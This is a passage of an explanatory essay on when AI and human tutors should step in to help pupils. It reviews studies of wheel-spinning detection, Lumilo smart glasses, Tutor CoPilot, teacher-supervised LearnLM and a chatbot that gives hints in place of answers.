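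Koedinger and Aleven (2007) explored the problem of when to help a learner, known as the assistance dilemma. Helping too early deprives learners of useful effort, while helping too late leaves them stuck. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, the old debate between supporters of direct instruction and discovery learning is largely about this problem, and neither side is right in general. The best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and what the learner already knows.

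A teacher can also give partial help instead of staying silent or giving the answer. She could ask the pupil to put the wrong answer, 7, back into the equation. The left side would come to 22 instead of 18, so the pupil would know there was a mistake but would still have to find it. A teacher who helps in small steps like this loses less by stepping in early.

### How software notices that a pupil is stuck

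A teacher with 30 pupils working at screens can't see which of them need her. Some may be "wheel spinning", which is researchers' term for practising a skill without getting any closer to mastering it. Beck and Gong (2013) proposed a simple detection rule that counts a pupil as wheel spinning if she never gets three answers in a row right in her first ten attempts at a skill. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019) later tested this rule in *Early detection of wheel spinning*.

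Suppose the algebra pupil's first ten answers to exercises with brackets are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. She has four right answers but never three in a row, so she counts as stuck under the rule. The rule is easy for a teacher to understand, but identifying a stuck pupil takes ten attempts, and by then she may have wasted most of a lesson.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained several models to predict the verdict earlier, using records from algebra and geometry programs. With data from three attempts or fewer, almost all the models were right in fewer than 20% of their alerts and identified fewer than 20% of the stuck pupils. After four attempts, one of the best models was right in 77.2% of its alerts and identified 63.5% of the stuck pupils.

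Imagine 1,000 pupils learning one skill, of whom 100 will stay stuck without help. That is about the rate in the geometry records. If the model performed equally well here, its alerts after the fourth attempt would look like this:

| | Teacher gets an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil would stay stuck | 64 | 36 |
| Pupil would work it out | 19 | 881 |

Each time a class of 30 learned a new skill, the teacher would get about two correct alerts and miss one stuck pupil. The teacher would also make roughly one needless visit for every two skills.

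Whether this is good enough depends on the harm from each kind of error. Suppose a visit to a stuck pupil saves her six minutes of useless practice, and a needless visit does harm equal to two minutes, counting the teacher's time and the pupil's interrupted work. (Both figures are invented.) The 19 false alerts then lose 38 minutes, while the 36 missed pupils lose 216. On these figures, the software should send more alerts, even though that would mean more false ones. Under the threshold rule that Horvitz used for his email assistant, it should alert the teacher whenever the chance that a pupil is stuck is above 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%.

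On a busy day, when other stuck pupils are waiting, a needless visit might do harm equal to 18 minutes, which would raise the threshold to 75%. A teacher should therefore be able to adjust how readily the software alerts her.

The model's accuracy figures also depend on what counts as stuck. Zhang and colleagues compared Beck and Gong's rule with another that uses the software's estimate of how likely the pupil is to get the next exercise right. The second rule is applied once one more answer, right or wrong, would hardly change that estimate. The pupil then counts as having mastered the skill if the estimate is close to its maximum, and as stuck otherwise. Of the cases classed as stuck by at least one rule, only 14% to 42% were classed as stuck by both, depending on the set of records. The rules disagreed mostly about pupils whose results fluctuated, such as one who starts with a run of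 wrong answers and then improves. An alert that is false under one rule may therefore be correct under the other, and neither rule establishes that a visit from the teacher would help.

Detection also depends on how often students get stuck. In one set of algebra records, Beck and Gong's rule classed only 0.56% of cases as stuck, and every model missed nearly all of them.

Once a pupil is found to be stuck, she also needs help that works. Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied Filipino students who were using a program about scatterplots. They concluded that confusion, but not boredom, caused wheel spinning. An automated helper called Scooter the Tutor had no detectable effect on wheel spinning. If the software's explanations confuse a pupil, more of the same software may not help her, which is a reason to call a person.

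### Teachers with alerts in their glasses

Lumilo is a pair of smart glasses that shows a teacher symbols floating above her pupils' heads while they work with a tutoring program. A red question mark means a pupil probably won't master a skill without help from outside the software. According to The Hechinger Report, "Zzz" means a pupil has done nothing for two minutes, and other symbols show that she is avoiding hints she needs or clicking through hints without thinking. The teacher can select a pupil to see that pupil's recent mistakes.

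Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe an experiment first published in 2018, in which 343 pupils in 18 American classrooms used a program for solving linear equations. The pupils took a test, worked with the program for two lessons and took another test. The researchers analysed the 286 who were present throughout. They randomly assigned each classroom to one of three conditions, and spread the conditions across each teacher's classes:

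- The teacher walked around the room as usual, without glasses.
- The teacher wore glasses that let her view any pupil's screen from a distance but showed no alerts or analysis.
- The teacher wore the full version of Lumilo.

Pupils learned most with the full version of the glasses and least with no glasses. Holstein and Aleven plot these gains in their article but don't give an effect size. The Hechinger Report says the limited version alone produced more than half of the improvement.

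Something other than better teaching may have caused part of that improvement. Pupils worked more diligently and tried to cheat the program less when they saw their teacher wearing the glasses. Tes (2018), a British education magazine, quotes the original paper's suggestion that knowing a teacher was monitoring them may have motivated the pupils. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that he expected this effect to fade as the novelty wore off, and that he wouldn't encourage a feeling of being policed. Without the second condition, the researchers would have credited the alerts with the whole improvement.

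The alerts also led teachers with the full version to spend much more of their time with pupils who had done badly on the first test, and those pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other two conditions. Pupils who had started with high scores did about as well in all three conditions. In the two conditions without the full version, the pupils who already knew the most tended to benefit most from the program.

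During earlier trials of the glasses, teachers spent an average of about 24 seconds on each visit, often just asking a pupil what she should do next or telling her that she could manage. They also found explanations that the software could not find. In one case, Lumilo showed that a pupil might not be working. The teacher thought this was out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling, and learned that the pupil had just been through a break-up. The teacher offered a day off from maths.

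The experiment can separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of wearing the glasses, but not the teacher's contribution from the program's, because every class had both. It shows that teachers helped pupils more when software showed them where to go, which is the nearest thing here to evidence that the timing of human help matters. But the result comes from 18 classrooms and two lessons, and the program was an older kind of tutor with no chatbot. The pandemic stopped a larger national study. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a new grant of nearly $2 million to develop and pilot a similar tool by June 2027.

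### Tutors who can ask an AI for advice

Unlike Lumilo, where the software decides when to call a person, Tutor CoPilot makes suggestions when a human tutor presses a button during an online chat with a pupil who has made a mistake. It suggests three replies, which the tutor can edit, regenerate or ignore. The tutor can also choose a different teaching strategy from a list. The pupil never communicates with the AI.

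Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot with a company that tutors pupils in a school district in the southern United States. They randomly gave the tool to about half of the tutors. From late March to mid-May 2024, 783 of the tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12), all of whom had scored below the expected level in maths.

The main outcome was whether pupils passed the exit ticket, a short test required before the next lesson. They passed in 62% of sessions with tutors without the tool and 66% of sessions with tutors who had it. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% among tutors whom the company had rated lowest, and from 61% to 68% among the least experienced. Better tutors gained less, perhaps because they already knew what to say.

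Tutors with the tool asked pupils about 10% more often to explain their thinking, while tutors without it gave about 10% more generic praise, such as "That's a good try!" These differences make it more plausible that the tool improved the teaching. The researchers estimated that it costs about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small effect could be worthwhile.

Tutors often didn't use the button. They clicked it just over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, and one session could include several clicks. The researchers estimate that using the tool, rather than just having it, raised the chance of passing by 14 percentage points. Together with the overall gain of 4 points, this implies that tutors used it in about three sessions in ten. The 14-point estimate is less reliable because it assumes that the tool made no difference when nobody pressed the button. But tutors may have remembered good phrases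 from earlier sessions, and those with the tool had also received some extra training.

It is unclear whether the benefit lasted. Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by year-end maths scores, which did not improve significantly. The test was weak because the trial lasted only seven weeks and most pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool. Pupils' opinions of their tutors also didn't change.

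Every pupil in this trial had a human tutor, so the trial measured the effect of adding AI advice to human tutoring. Measuring what the tutors added to the AI would have required a third group of pupils who received the AI's suggestions directly. The tutors' judgement probably mattered, because some said that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's age and that they had to simplify them.

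### Tutors who approve each message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports on a British trial in which an AI wrote the messages and a person approved them. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. Google has since recommended newer models for this kind of work.

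Pupils received help as soon as they got the first question in a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM. In LearnLM's chats, a qualified teacher read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. Pupils couldn't tell which kind of chat they were in.

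The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji. Of the changes they made, 44.3% were about pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had lost patience or already understood. One tutor described a typical pupil's reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone, such as by greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before.

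Tutors edited about one in nine of LearnLM's drafts for pace. Its questions were usually sound, but the tutors had to judge when a pupil had had enough of them, which is the assistance dilemma in practice. Eedi's rule of offering help after a single wrong answer may have contributed to the problem, since some of those answers were presumably slips, and a pupil who has made a slip doesn't need a long conversation.

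The high approval rate doesn't prove that the drafts were good, since people often approve things they should have stopped. The researchers report only five factual errors and no harmful content. But as they describe it, the tutors' review covered the 926 drafts that had been edited or rewritten, so it would not have found errors in the messages tutors approved.

The results for learning were encouraging:

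| What the pupil got right | Guessing | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 33.3% | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 66.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 25.0% | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because the pupil had to answer a question on a new topic without help. On the first two measures, a pupil could succeed by remembering what her tutor had just told her. This probably explains why tutoring beat hints by more than 25 percentage points on the repeated question, but by only 4.5 points (human tutors) or 10 points (LearnLM) in the next unit.

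Supervised LearnLM did 5.5 points better than human tutors on that measure, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better. A safer conclusion is that it did about as well as human tutors, and possibly better. The same tutors worked in both kinds of chat, and some said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

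The comparison with human tutors shows the effect of having AI draft messages that a tutor then checks. It doesn't show whether the checking helped, because no pupils chatted with LearnLM unsupervised. The tutors' changes may have been essential to keeping pupils engaged, or pupils may have learned just as much from the original drafts. A school would need to know this before deciding whether to pay for supervision.

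A trial could answer the question by comparing three groups of pupils: one using the AI alone, one using it with a tutor who approves every message, and one using it with a tutor who steps in only when software detects that a pupil is stuck or frustrated. The third group's tutor would be "on the loop", meaning they supervise the AI without approving each message. Tutors most often edited messages because of pace, so this lighter supervision might keep much of the benefit. All three groups should take a test without help some weeks later.

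The saving in tutors' time is also uncertain. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils at once. But tutors switched between the two kinds of chat during the same lessons, so the trial couldn't measure how many more pupils they could handle. Conditions also favoured the AI, because LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Such information would be much harder to provide for an essay on the causes of a war.

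### Software that limits its own help

A chatbot can also hold back without a tutor present. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms across three grades, during four 90-minute maths sessions.

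One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. All three groups then took a test without the chatbots.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. On the later test without help, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. All three figures are relative differences, not percentage points. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm.

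Pupils using GPT Base did better in practice but worse on the test, and only the test measured what they could do alone. GPT Tutor's users more than doubled their practice scores, but their reported benefit on the test was that they avoided most of the loss seen with GPT Base. This is a good reason to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but it gives little reason to prefer GPT Tutor to a textbook.

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to the software the pupils had. But GPT Tutor combined the teachers' input with a rule against giving answers, so the experiment doesn't show which part prevented the harm. The teachers also intervened differently from a tutor, because they influenced the help in advance rather than deciding case by case when a pupil should get it.

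GPT-4 is now an old model, and it isn't obvious which way a newer one would change the results. A newer model would make fewer mistakes in its explanations, which should help pupils who read them. But copying its answers would also work more often, and pupils would have less reason to check them.

Pupils can give right answers without learning, as when they let an agent do their homework. Beck and Gong's rule would have classed many GPT Base users as making good progress, so a teacher who relied on its alerts would have helped other pupils instead.

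The dashboard that Ma and colleagues designed might help a teacher notice such a pupil, since it is also meant to flag repeated misconceptions and a failure to check the AI's work, and to suggest how she could follow up. Its summaries come after the session, so they can help her decide whom to speak to later but not when to interrupt. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether anyone learned more.
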